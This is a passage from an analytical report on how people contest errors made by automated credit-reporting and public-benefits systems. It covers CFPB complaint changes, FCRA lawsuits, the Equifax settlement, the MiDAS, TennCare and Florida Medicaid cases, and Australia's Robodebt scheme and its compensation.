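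The agency announced further changes on June 24. People who create an online account now have to verify both an email address and a mobile number. This should make mass filing harder, but it also affects people who have no mobile phone and elderly people who rely on relatives to handle their affairs. The agency said it was preparing guidance for those relatives. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) reports the Center's fear that the extra steps will lead some people to abandon valid complaints.

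The CFPB is also considering letting bureaus return a complaint if the consumer has not disputed the entry first. Of every 100 people who complain about an error at TransUnion, about 90 say they have already disputed it, but TransUnion confirms this for only about 30. If the rule relied on the company's records, TransUnion could return the complaints of the other 60 who say they disputed the error. They would then have to prove they had sent a dispute before anyone looked at the error itself, and someone who disputed by phone or lost her tracking number might not be able to. The agency says it is working with the bureaus on better ways to identify earlier disputes, and the rule's fairness would depend on that work.

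One of the June changes was a new CFPB manual for companies that defines each closure category. It should help consumers in the long run, because relief should mean the same thing at all three bureaus. But rates from before and after the manual will not be comparable, so it will be harder to tell whether Experian and TransUnion recover. The agency may also have fewer people to check how companies use the categories. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to shrink the CFPB's consumer response team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

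In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing complainants' written accounts. It said they were unverified and one-sided, could mislead consumers, and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It moved older accounts to a separate archive and still sends new complaints to the companies. Complainants therefore lose little directly, apart from some leverage over companies that dislike bad publicity.

The larger loss falls on other people with the same problem. A consumer who reads ten accounts of a lender reporting paid loans as unpaid has reason to think her own case is not a misunderstanding, and a lawyer or reporter can look for a pattern in them. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* quotes Ruth Susswein of the nonprofit Consumer Action, who says that hiding the details allows problems to "fester and grow". A single complaint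 proves nothing, as the CFPB says, but readers can allow for that, and software faults tend to produce many similar complaints.

### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

Private lawsuits put pressure on credit bureaus regardless of who runs the CFPB. A consumer who can't prove a loss can recover only $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, plus any punitive damages, so small cases depend on fee shifting, which requires a bureau that loses to pay the consumer's legal fees.

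Suppose a case takes 60 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, or $24,000. Few people would pay that to win $1,000. If the bureau has to pay the fee when it loses, a lawyer with an 80% chance of winning can expect $19,200, which may be enough to take the case without charging the client. At 40%, the expected fee is $9,600, and most lawyers would decline. The rule therefore helps people with clear proof much more than people whose evidence is held by the bureau or the lender.

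A consumer who wins at trial may still lose on appeal. The trade publication insideARM (2026) reported in July that a federal appeals court had reversed a $500,000 jury verdict for a consumer against a debt collector that had supplied credit data. Her lawyers could not count on a fee until the appeal was over.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited who can bring these cases in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Sergio Ramirez had tried to buy a car, but the dealer refused to sell to him because his credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $60 million to him and 8,184 other people with similar alerts, and an appeals court cut the award to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone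 to a business could recover damages over the false alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the alerts on the other 6,332 people to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, which harms no one because it is never sent.

Under this rule, a consumer who finds an error before any lender sees it may do all the work of disputing it and have no claim in federal court for the false entry itself. The bureau also has less reason to fix errors in reports it has not yet sold. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that state courts could still hear such cases, but that option has since narrowed in at least one state. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, described an Illinois ruling that also blocks people without a concrete injury from suing in that state's courts.

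Consumers are nevertheless suing more often. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that suits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act rose by 37.4% in 2025. *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (Anthony, 2026) counts 894 such suits in May 2026 and reports that the total for the first five months was up 42.8% from a year earlier. The blog's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* page reports that filings rose again in September.

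Lawsuits may be filling the gap the CFPB left, but there are other possible explanations. Complaints grew even faster than suits in 2025, so the rise in suits may just reflect more unhappy people. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* also cites a forecast by the legal data company Lex Machina that AI tools will prompt more suits. Whatever the cause, the courts handle only a small fraction of the problem. If complaints have stayed near their 2025 average, there is roughly one lawsuit for every 500 credit-reporting complaints.

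### The $100 million coding error

Class actions let many people share the cost of one lawsuit. The largest under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), according to the lawyers who brought it, concerns an Equifax coding error that lasted from March 17 to April 8, 2022. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that about 4 million people were affected. The $100 million settlement exceeds the combined total of the ten largest class settlements in 2025 under the FCRA and two related consumer laws, which Duane Morris puts at $74.77 million.

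The $100 million comes to $25 per class member. If the plaintiffs had proved a wilful violation at trial, even the minimum award of $100 each would have totaled $400 million. They might also have won nothing, and Equifax admits no liability. In January 2025, New York had already settled with the company over the same error for $725,000. That was less than $10 for each of the more than 75,000 New Yorkers affected, and part of it was a penalty.

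Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement come out of the $100 million, and everyone who files a valid claim gets a proportional share of the rest. If those costs take a third, each person would get about $17 if all 4 million claim, or about $220 if 300,000 do. The harm was probably very uneven, but a person who lost a mortgage gets no more than someone whose score moved by two points. Equifax has said that fewer than 300,000 people had a score change of 25 points or more, according to Kiplinger's *Equifax $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*.

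People who do nothing get no money but still give up their right to sue over the error, unless they opt out in time. Equifax gets none of the fund back, however few people claim, so the claims process affects only how the victims divide it. This matters for deterrence because the company can't save money by making the form tedious or the notice easy to miss.

The settlement also spares class members the hardest part of contesting a score, which is discovering and proving that it was wrong. In 2022 Equifax did its own analysis of what the scores would have been without the error, and the agreement uses this analysis to determine who belongs to the class. The class includes only people whose wrong scores or related data went to a third party, so it is also consistent with *Ramirez*.

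Even so, the court will not decide on final approval until at least January 2027, almost five years after the error. A class action also depends on one fault affecting many people in the same way. Sheppard's suit is about who owes one student loan. Proving who owes it would not help correct anyone else's credit file, so she has no class to share the cost with.

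## United States court cases on benefits systems

Unlike Rebecca Sheppard, people who lose a public benefit through faulty software can often sue as a class, because the same fault affects thousands of them. Their lawsuits also produce evidence that complaint data don't include, since officials must testify under oath and the agency must hand over its manuals and internal reports.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

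In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared the earnings workers reported with those their employers reported and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Many mismatches had innocent causes. MiDAS could spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked while claiming. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with annual income.

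In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, handled suspected fraud. MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer had reason to check. If she did not reply within 10 days, the software found that she had committed fraud. She then owed the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest, so a $1,000 overpayment became a debt of more than $5,000. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could seize her wages and tax refunds.

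An agency that accuses someone of fraud would normally have to prove it. MiDAS treated a worker's failure to answer questions as proof, which shifted the burden to the worker, who might not know she had been asked anything.

The reported error rates for MiDAS differ mainly in their denominators. Most come from the agency's own later review of its fraud findings.

| Fraud findings counted | Number | Share that did not stand |
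|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone, first batch reviewed | About 22,400 | 93% |
| Made by software alone, full review | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |
| Appealed by the worker | Only those who appealed | 92% (judges upheld fraud in 8%) |

The 93% is therefore a share of only the first batch of findings that no human had reviewed. None of these figures is an error rate for unemployment claims in general. Some workers whose findings were reversed had still received too much through an honest mistake, and could have to repay the excess without the penalty.

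The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped.

In Michigan, the reversal rate on appeal was close to the overall error rate, unlike in *Mathews*, where it was a poor guide. When 85% of findings are wrong, people who appeal can't be much more likely than others to have received a wrong one. Anyone at the agency who had tracked the first few dozen appeals would have had good reason to suspect the software, and a random sample of 20 automatic findings would have included about 17 wrong ones.

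### Why most of the accused got no damages

Grant Bauserman and two other workers sued the agency in a Michigan court in September 2015. The state argued that they had missed Michigan's six-month deadline for notifying it of such a claim. A lower court counted the six months from the fraud notices and dismissed the case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the first seizure of money instead, which allowed Bauserman and one of the others to continue the suit.

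The same ruling limited the case to people whose money the agency first took after March 2015, six months before the suit was filed in September 2015. Workers who lost wages or tax refunds in 2014 had suffered the same wrong for longer, but nobody had filed in time for them. This cut-off is the main reason the eventual settlement listed about 8,100 claimants, although the software had accused some 40,000 people.

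In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that the workers could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. If all 8,100 claimed, the settlement would pay about $2,470 each before lawyers' fees.

The agency separately returned about $21 million that it had wrongly collected. Workers outside the settlement could get such refunds, but they still bore the losses that refunds didn't cover, such as those from a bankruptcy or a lost apartment.

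### Tennessee: errors left for enrollees to find

TennCare, Tennessee's version of Medicaid, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS encodes the programme's rules in an algorithm and can approve or end coverage without a human decision. The class action *A.M.C. v. Smith*, filed in 2020, concerned what happened when TEDS made wrong decisions. After a five-day trial in November 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

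Some errors began when TennCare moved its old records into the new system, TEDS. Michael Hill qualified in a category for people who became disabled before the age of 22 and receive Social Security through a parent. The rules for that category ignore the Social Security income. TEDS put him in a different category, which ignores less of it, and calculated that his income was too high. Kerry Vaughn lost her place in the same way. For several months the software did not consistently load the markers that identified such people. Until 2020 TennCare's workers had to search for the markers by hand, and they did not always do so. As late as May 2023 an employee who looked only in the usual place wrongly marked another disabled man's coverage for termination.

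The error in DiJuana Davis's case was even harder to detect. Her family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so TennCare merged the two and began sending her letters to the wrong address. She never received them, and when she did not reply, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out three days later by calling, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

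According to the court, TennCare had no way of knowing which people it had put in the wrong household. It relied on them to appeal or apply again. Shavell's argument for relying on appeals assumes that people know about the decision, but the error in Davis's file also kept the notice from reaching her. TennCare made this worse by refusing to accept never having received a letter as a good reason for missing a deadline. The court held this policy unconstitutional.

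People who did receive a notice faced other obstacles. The notices gave them 40 days to appeal, or 20 if they wanted to keep their coverage in the meantime. The notices left out that a missed deadline could be excused for good cause, and that people could have their case reconsidered if they sent in missing papers within 90 days. They cited a 95-page set of regulations as the legal basis for the decision. Every notice also stated that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, which the court found misleading because TEDS sometimes had not done so.

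TennCare granted a hearing only if the person appealing raised what it called a valid factual dispute, and the court found that this screen denied hearings to people who were entitled to them. An operator has some reason to screen out hopeless appeals, as the credit bureaus do with suspicious letters. But TennCare required people to identify a factual mistake after sending them a notice that didn't set out the facts.

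People could have to do a lot of work to protect even an accurate decision. Andrea Riley, who handles paperwork for her autistic son, tried to correct his details on TennCare's website. The site added a dollar sign to the number of hours he worked each week, and she feared TennCare would read 14 hours as $14 an hour. It also repeatedly logged her out when she tried to change another setting. She did not bother to call the help line about these problems because staff had transferred her to the wrong departments when she called before. Her son never lost coverage, so a count of wrongful terminations would not include the time she spent.

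The enrollees failed to prove some of their allegations, such as that TennCare had no system at all for helping disabled people with the process. TennCare also had reasonable grounds to automate, since neither of its old systems could decide eligibility by itself and TEDS can often approve someone overnight. The judge praised many of TennCare's staff, but wrote that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get care they are entitled to.

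The class asked for new procedures, restored coverage, and letters telling people how to ask the state for past benefits, but it did not seek damages. The 2024 opinion, issued five years after Davis missed her operation, settled only whether TennCare had broken the law. The judge had postponed the question of what the state could afford until that was decided.

### Florida: notices that left out the numbers

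During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep almost all Medicaid recipients enrolled. When that arrangement ended, Florida rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people in a year. In August 2023, several people who had lost coverage sued over the letters notifying them. The case, *Chianne D.*, was about whether anyone could tell from these letters if the state had made a mistake.

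U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) sets out how Florida decides whether a family earns too much. A mother who wanted to check the result would have to:

1. Work out how many people count as her family. This depends largely on who claims whom for tax, so it may differ from the number of people in her home.
2. Add up their taxable income, leave out items such as child support, and subtract deductions such as health insurance premiums.
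3. Convert weekly or fortnightly pay into a monthly amount.
4. Find the income limit for her family size and type of coverage, and subtract one or two further allowances from her income before comparing them.

Without the state's figures, she could do all of this correctly and still not know which one was wrong. The class consisted of people whose notices omitted either the income the state had used or the limit it had applied.

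The income limits were in a public table, but the table was nearly useless to anyone without training. It did not explain how to determine family size, and for years it omitted the fact that the amounts were monthly. The judge, Marcia Morales Howard, wrote that she understood it only after hearing much testimony. She also found errors in the agency's manual. She asked a state official why Florida could not publish one income limit with the allowances already included, and he could think of no reason.

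Florida argued that the Constitution did not require a notice to contain individual facts. The state also argued that people are presumed to know the law and can get more information from a call centre or local office, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). This is a weak answer for people deciding whether to appeal, since they would have to seek out the state's reasons before they knew there was anything to dispute. The judge found those other sources of information inadequate. WUSF (2026) reported that she called the notices "vague, confusing and often incorrect and misleading".

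In January 2026 the judge ordered Florida to stop ending people's coverage because of their income until its notices gave adequate reasons, and to send corrected notices to people it had already cut off. The state had described improving the notices as an "extra-large project", although its computers already held the details the notices needed.

### The price of a better letter

When Florida asked the judge to suspend her order during its appeal, it had to estimate the order's cost. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026) records the state's estimates. The last column divides each estimate by 1.2 million, the state's count of the people it had cut off without adequate notice.

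| Item | State's estimate | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the standard notice (2,368 hours of work) | $370,900 | $0.31 |
| Preparing the corrected notices (824 hours) | $116,700 | $0.10 |
| Posting them | $936,000 | $0.78 |
| One month of restored coverage for everyone | Over $300 million | Over $250 |

The letters therefore cost about $1.19 a person, less than half a percent of the cost of one month's coverage. The Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid notice battle heads to federal appeals court* gives the class size as nearly 500,000. For a class that size, the letters would cost about $2.85 a person, which is still cheap compared with a lawyer's time or an uninsured visit to a doctor.

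The pause in terminations was the expensive part. Florida estimated that it would cost $14 million to $16 million in the first month and more than $300 million over six months. The second figure makes sense if each month adds another group of people who keep their coverage. At $15 million a group, the cost would be $15 million in the first month, $30 million in the second and $90 million in the sixth, for a total of $315 million. If Florida fixed the notices in three months, the total would be $90 million. The judge wrote that Florida could limit the cost by working faster, much as the *Goldberg* Court had told New York.

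Florida could also have avoided the rush by revising the notices earlier. The judge found that officials had known of criticism of the notices since at least 2018, when researchers at the University of Minnesota reported it in a study for an agency that advises Congress. She accepted the study as proof only that officials had heard the criticism, not that it was right. She had raised her own concerns at a hearing in December 2023. If Florida had revised the notices then, it would still have paid for the programming but would have avoided the cost of the pause.

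The judge agreed that Florida would never recover its spending if it won on appeal. But she refused to let the state go on violating people's rights "because compliance is too expensive", and noted that it had cited no case in which a court had accepted that argument. Florida had stressed that the money would go to people it had found ineligible. She replied that they needed a chance to dispute that finding, and that the state itself recognised that errors were inevitable.

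On April 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit also refused to suspend the order, in its one-sentence *Order of the Court* (2026). Florida told the trial court in its *Notice of Compliance* (2026) that it had sent the corrected notices by May 1. Nearly one million revised notices went out within months, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*, though the group says significant problems remain. The appeals court upheld the ruling on November 4. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, reports that before ending people's Medicaid coverage over income, Florida must now tell them the figures it used.

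Even so, the order left much of the work to the people who had lost coverage. The judge chose corrected notices over restoring everyone's coverage, partly because of the cost and confusion that mass restoration would cause. A mother who lost Medicaid in mid-2023 may have waited almost three years for a usable explanation, and then had to request a hearing. The judge also excused Florida from its usual 90-day deadline for these hearings, so her wait could be longer, but she could ask for coverage in the meantime.

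In November 2023, by contrast, Oregon's health authority announced that it was restoring medical benefits for people in one programme whom it had found to be over the income or asset limits, and that it would pause further closures until it had improved its notices. The state therefore bore the cost of its unclear letters from the start. It also paid for some people who really were over the limits, which Florida would have had to do on a far larger scale if it had taken the same approach.

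### Formulas for care at home

Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much help disabled people received through Medicaid. Better notices would not have been enough there, because people needed to know how a formula had produced its result.

Idaho used a formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut some of those budgets, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong* and obtained the formula. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state had built it on flawed data and had not given people a fair way to challenge their budgets. The judge held that due process required standards that people could find out and check their own cases against.

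Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a person needed. The state then handed the decision to an algorithm, and some severely disabled people lost many hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and learned during the litigation that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. A state judge struck down the formula in 2018 because Arkansas had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

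An individual could hardly have found the Arkansas error. A woman with cerebral palsy would know that her hours had fallen although her condition had not improved, but neither she nor the nurse who entered her answers could know that the software had mishandled her diagnosis. Finding the error took lawyers who could use a court's power to demand documents and question witnesses.

### What the software companies paid

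The software companies have mostly avoided paying. In 2017, Michigan workers filed a federal suit against the companies that had built or overseen MiDAS. The trial court allowed constitutional claims against them to proceed in 2018, because a private company that performs a state's function can sometimes count as part of the state. But the state paid the refunds and the $20 million in the *Bauserman* settlement.

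TennCare's director was the only defendant in the Tennessee case. The court's findings suggest why a claim against Deloitte would have been difficult. Deloitte built TEDS under guidance from the federal Medicaid agency, and a TennCare official had the final say on the design. The company could argue that it had delivered what its customer approved, while an enrollee would have to work out whether each fault came from the programming or the instructions. Pi and Proctor describe this as the "many hands" problem. Suing the agency avoids this problem because the agency owes people a lawful decision no matter who wrote the code.

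The agency can then try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract, but it might not if it needs the same company to repair the system. Deloitte still maintains TEDS under contract, and Florida's plan for revising its notices relied on vendor staff.

### Who paid for the cases, and who had none

| Case | From suit to main result | What the result gave people |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, *Bauserman* | 2015 to 2024 | Money for up to about 8,100 |
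| Tennessee, *A.M.C.* | 2020 to 2024 | A ruling that the state had broken the law |
| Florida, *Chianne D.* | 2023 to 2026 | New notices and another chance to appeal |
| Idaho, *K.W.* | 2012 to 2016 | An order to repair the budget system |
| Arkansas, state court | 2017 to 2018 | The end of the formula |

Only the Michigan case in this table was mainly about damages, and private lawyers brought it because they could take their fee from a settlement. A case that seeks better notices produces no money from which to take a fee. The Florida Health Justice Project and the National Health Law Program brought the Florida suit (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026, *Case Explainer*), and they had to fund years of work before they knew whether they would win.

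Federal civil rights law lets winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees from the state, and the Tennessee class asked for them. This moves part of the cost to the operator, but only at the end of the case. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who win a temporary order are not entitled to fees if the state then changes its law and the case ends without a final ruling. A charity that sues can therefore get people what they needed and still have to pay for the lawsuit.

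Taxpayers paid most of what the agencies owed. In Medicaid, many of those taxpayers live in other states, because the federal government covers about 60% of the cost in Florida and two thirds in Tennessee. Officials and their departments may not lose any money. By Posner's reasoning, this weakens their incentive to prevent further errors, although an agency would probably find it harder to ignore the prospect of a judge halting all income-based terminations, as in Florida, than a payment from the general budget.

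The reported cases are likely to be worse than average, because lawyers look for faults that affect many people and for plaintiffs with clear, sympathetic stories. They are therefore a poor guide to benefits software in general. But court records leave out people whose problem was too small or too unusual to interest a lawyer, and people who never suspected an error. *Bauserman* was limited to 2015 onwards only because no one had brought the case sooner.

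The cases also seldom establish how often a system is wrong. The Florida and Tennessee courts could find the procedures unlawful without counting how many people had wrongly lost coverage. An error rate is available for Michigan because the agency reviewed its fraud findings under a settlement of another federal suit. Florida may soon provide comparable data. The judge ordered the state to report every 30 days, starting in August 2026, how many people had requested a hearing after a corrected notice, how many had their coverage restored while they waited, and how many cases it had resolved.

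## Australia and the Netherlands: inquiries and mass compensation

Lawsuits over benefits software rarely establish the total cost of what happened. That cost is easier to estimate in Australia and the Netherlands, because each country pursued large numbers of people for benefit debts, held a national inquiry, and then tried to compensate everyone it had wronged. The two governments took nearly opposite positions on how much those people should have to prove before being paid.

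### How an average became a debt

Robodebt was an automated debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from mid-2015 to November 2019. The software took the income that a welfare recipient's employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over a period of up to a year, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency.

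Suppose a woman was out of work for the first half of a year and claimed a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then found a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
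| Benefit she received, correctly | A$550 | None |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$100 | None |

She had reported her income accurately and owed nothing, but she appeared to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The department also assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which brought her debt to A$6,435.

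Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It also does little harm if a person claims all year and her earnings stay within the range where the benefit falls at a steady rate as earnings rise, because the errors cancel out. Few people on benefits fit either description. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, in which almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings and many people claimed for only part of a year.

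### Who had to find the payslips

The department had used data matching before 2015, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) writes that staff picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked both the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, staff stopped using their power to question employers. The department gave the recipient an income figure, and she had to disprove it. If she didn't reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, she owed the money. MiDAS in Michigan similarly treated silence as proof of fraud.

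Disproving the figure could be hard. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11. A letter sent in 2016 might therefore concern wages from five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that for certain periods carried no contact number and did not explain how the debt had arisen. The inquiry heard that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements.

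The department could have demanded the same wage records from employers. Posner makes an exception to the usual burden of proof when the other side can produce the evidence more cheaply, and that exception closely fits this case. In any event, Australian law required the department to establish the debt. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), published while the scheme was still running, pointed out that the government had never publicly explained its legal basis for making recipients disprove the debt.

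The government spent very little to issue debts because it left the investigation to recipients. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports that the number of debts issued rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at its peak. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court put the debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The average claim was roughly A$4,070 and the average recovery about A$1,970, from people many of whom were living on benefits.

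Carney gives a larger count, 794,000 debts raised against 526,000 people, but a slightly lower total of A$1.751 billion. The two sets of figures are probably based on different definitions of a robodebt.

### Why winning at the tribunal helped nobody else

A person who disputed a robodebt first had to ask for an internal review. If that failed, she could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the decision aside. At the tribunal's first tier, hearings were private, the department normally did not attend, and decisions were not published. Either side could take the case to a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

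In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who was then a part-time member of the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions. According to Kyrou, it sent written submissions that skipped two of the questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge it. The department accepted the ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's incomes, and it didn't mention the ruling to tribunal members who heard later cases.

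The tribunal ruled against averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou, who cites the inquiry's report by page. The minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that the inquiry had found 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, but 431 is the better figure because The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* also takes it from the report. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 other cases. The department relied on this disagreement to continue averaging, although the inquiry found that those 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law.

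Accepting its losses without appeal cost the department little. If each of the 431 decisions cancelled a debt of average size, the total was about A$1.75 million, or 0.1% of what the department was claiming. An appeal to the second tier would have put the rest at risk. In May 2018, one official recommendation was to leave a decision unchallenged because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

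Shavell's argument that appeals are a cheap way of finding errors assumes that somebody has to act on what they reveal. In the robodebt case, the people best placed to act often did not know about the adverse decisions. The inquiry found that nobody had told the head of the department about them. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch testified that she had never read Carney's ruling. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Shared equally, that would have been about 33 per person a year, less than one a week.

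Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, can compel an agency to attend, and has a senior panel whose rulings other members must take into account. Its president must report recurring faults to ministers. Kyrou thinks these rules would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017, although he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case.

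Carney agrees that the route for individual appeals is now good, but he doubts that it can expose mass errors, because only one robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The inquiry's count of 545 decisions implies a rate closer to one in 1,500. He wants a regulator to audit automated systems directly, which the inquiry also asked the government to consider. Carney is one of the scheme's leading critics and not a neutral judge of it, but both figures support his doubt about individual appeals.

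### What officials knew

The tribunal's rulings were not the first warning. Beach's judgment quotes the inquiry's account of how the scheme began:

- In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in legislation.
- By early March, a proposal for Cabinet omitted averaging altogether and stated that no legislation was necessary.

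The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permitted, but the department never had the advice finalised.

A person disputing one debt could not have uncovered any of this. Even the lawyers who settled a class action in 2021 had not seen many of the documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had powers to obtain papers and question officials, and its hearings made thousands of documents public. This evidence allowed the lawyers to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The first settlement was for A$112 million, and the second, reached with the new evidence, provides up to A$548.5 million more.

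Robodebt and the Dutch affair show that an unlawful system can keep running despite years of successful appeals, and they make it possible to add up what such a system costs. But inquiries, like the American lawsuits, deal with the worst cases, so these two can't show how often agencies ignore their own mistakes or what it costs to contest a more ordinary mistake.

### What Robodebt cost the government

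Carney puts the cost to the government at A$2.4 billion. This overstates the loss, because most of it is debt that the government refunded or cancelled. About A$1 billion was debt it had never collected and was never owed, so cancelling it cost nothing. Another A$751 million was money it had taken from people who did not owe it and later refunded. The government's actual loss was the settlements, which come to at most A$660.5 million, plus the expense of running, defending and investigating the scheme.

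| 2026 settlement | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | Up to A$475 million | The government |
| Litigation funder | A$35 million | The compensation fund |
| Lead applicants and court-appointed barristers | Up to A$0.3 million | The compensation fund |
| Lawyers who brought the case | A$13.5 million | The government, on top of the fund |
| Running the settlement | Up to A$60 million | The government, on top of the fund |

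Roughly A$440 million is left for the people affected. The government pays the lawyers, as it would under a fee-shifting rule, but the victims pay the litigation funder. The funder, Omni Bridgeway, covered much of the cost of reopening the case in return for a share of any winnings.

The company asked for 15% of the fund, or A$71.25 million. Barristers appointed by the court to test the proposal suggested A$22.7 million, and the judge settled on A$35 million. That is between five and six times what the company had spent, depending on whether its insurance premium is counted. The judge accepted that probably nobody else would have funded the case, and that people would then have received nothing beyond the first settlement. The commission won't reduce the fixed payments that most people are likely to choose. If the fund runs short, people who ask for an individual assessment will bear the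 shortfall, and they tend to have the largest losses.

### Filing again to be paid

People had to register to receive anything. The judge put registrations at about 116,000 by the March 2026 deadline, or 34.4% of the class, and he also accepted people who registered by mid-May. These figures imply a class of about 337,000 people, of whom about 221,000 had not registered by March. The first settlement paid people without requiring them to register.

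Those who did register and qualify can take a fixed payment or try to prove a larger loss.

| Person's situation | Fixed payment | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| The government took money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or took more than she really owed | A$1,750 | None |
| The government took nothing, or no more than she really owed | A$1,000 | Some loss caused by the false debt |
| Her debt was based on income details she supplied after receiving a letter | Nothing | Not applicable |
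| A close relative of someone whose death a robodebt contributed to | Individual assessment only | The relationship, the cause of death, and a resulting psychiatric illness |

The government's records determine which group most people belong to, and the A$1,750 payment requires no evidence, so the government could presumably have paid many of these people without waiting for them to register. The judge thought the new settlement's greater complexity justified registration. Registration also limits the total payout. Paying A$1,750 to all 337,000 people would have cost A$590 million, far more than the fund contains, although some of them qualify for less or for nothing.

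The judge declined to treat the response rate as a sign of approval or discontent, noting that many class members probably struggle with any bureaucracy, even a benign one. Unlike Equifax, which gets none of its settlement fund back, the Australian government will recover any money left in its fund. The amount may be small, since the lawyers expect individual claims to use most of the fund.

People who choose an individual assessment can claim up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for some other non-financial harm, along with financial losses and aggravated damages, which have no cap. They need evidence, often from years ago. One objector told the court that victims had "lacked resources to seek medical assistance" at the time and so had no records. The judge replied that the administrators would no doubt take a sensible approach to missing documents.

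People who answered the first letter with their own income details get no compensation for the hours they spent finding payslips, even though the scheme required that work. They are excluded because the resulting debts were not based on averaging, which may be sound law.

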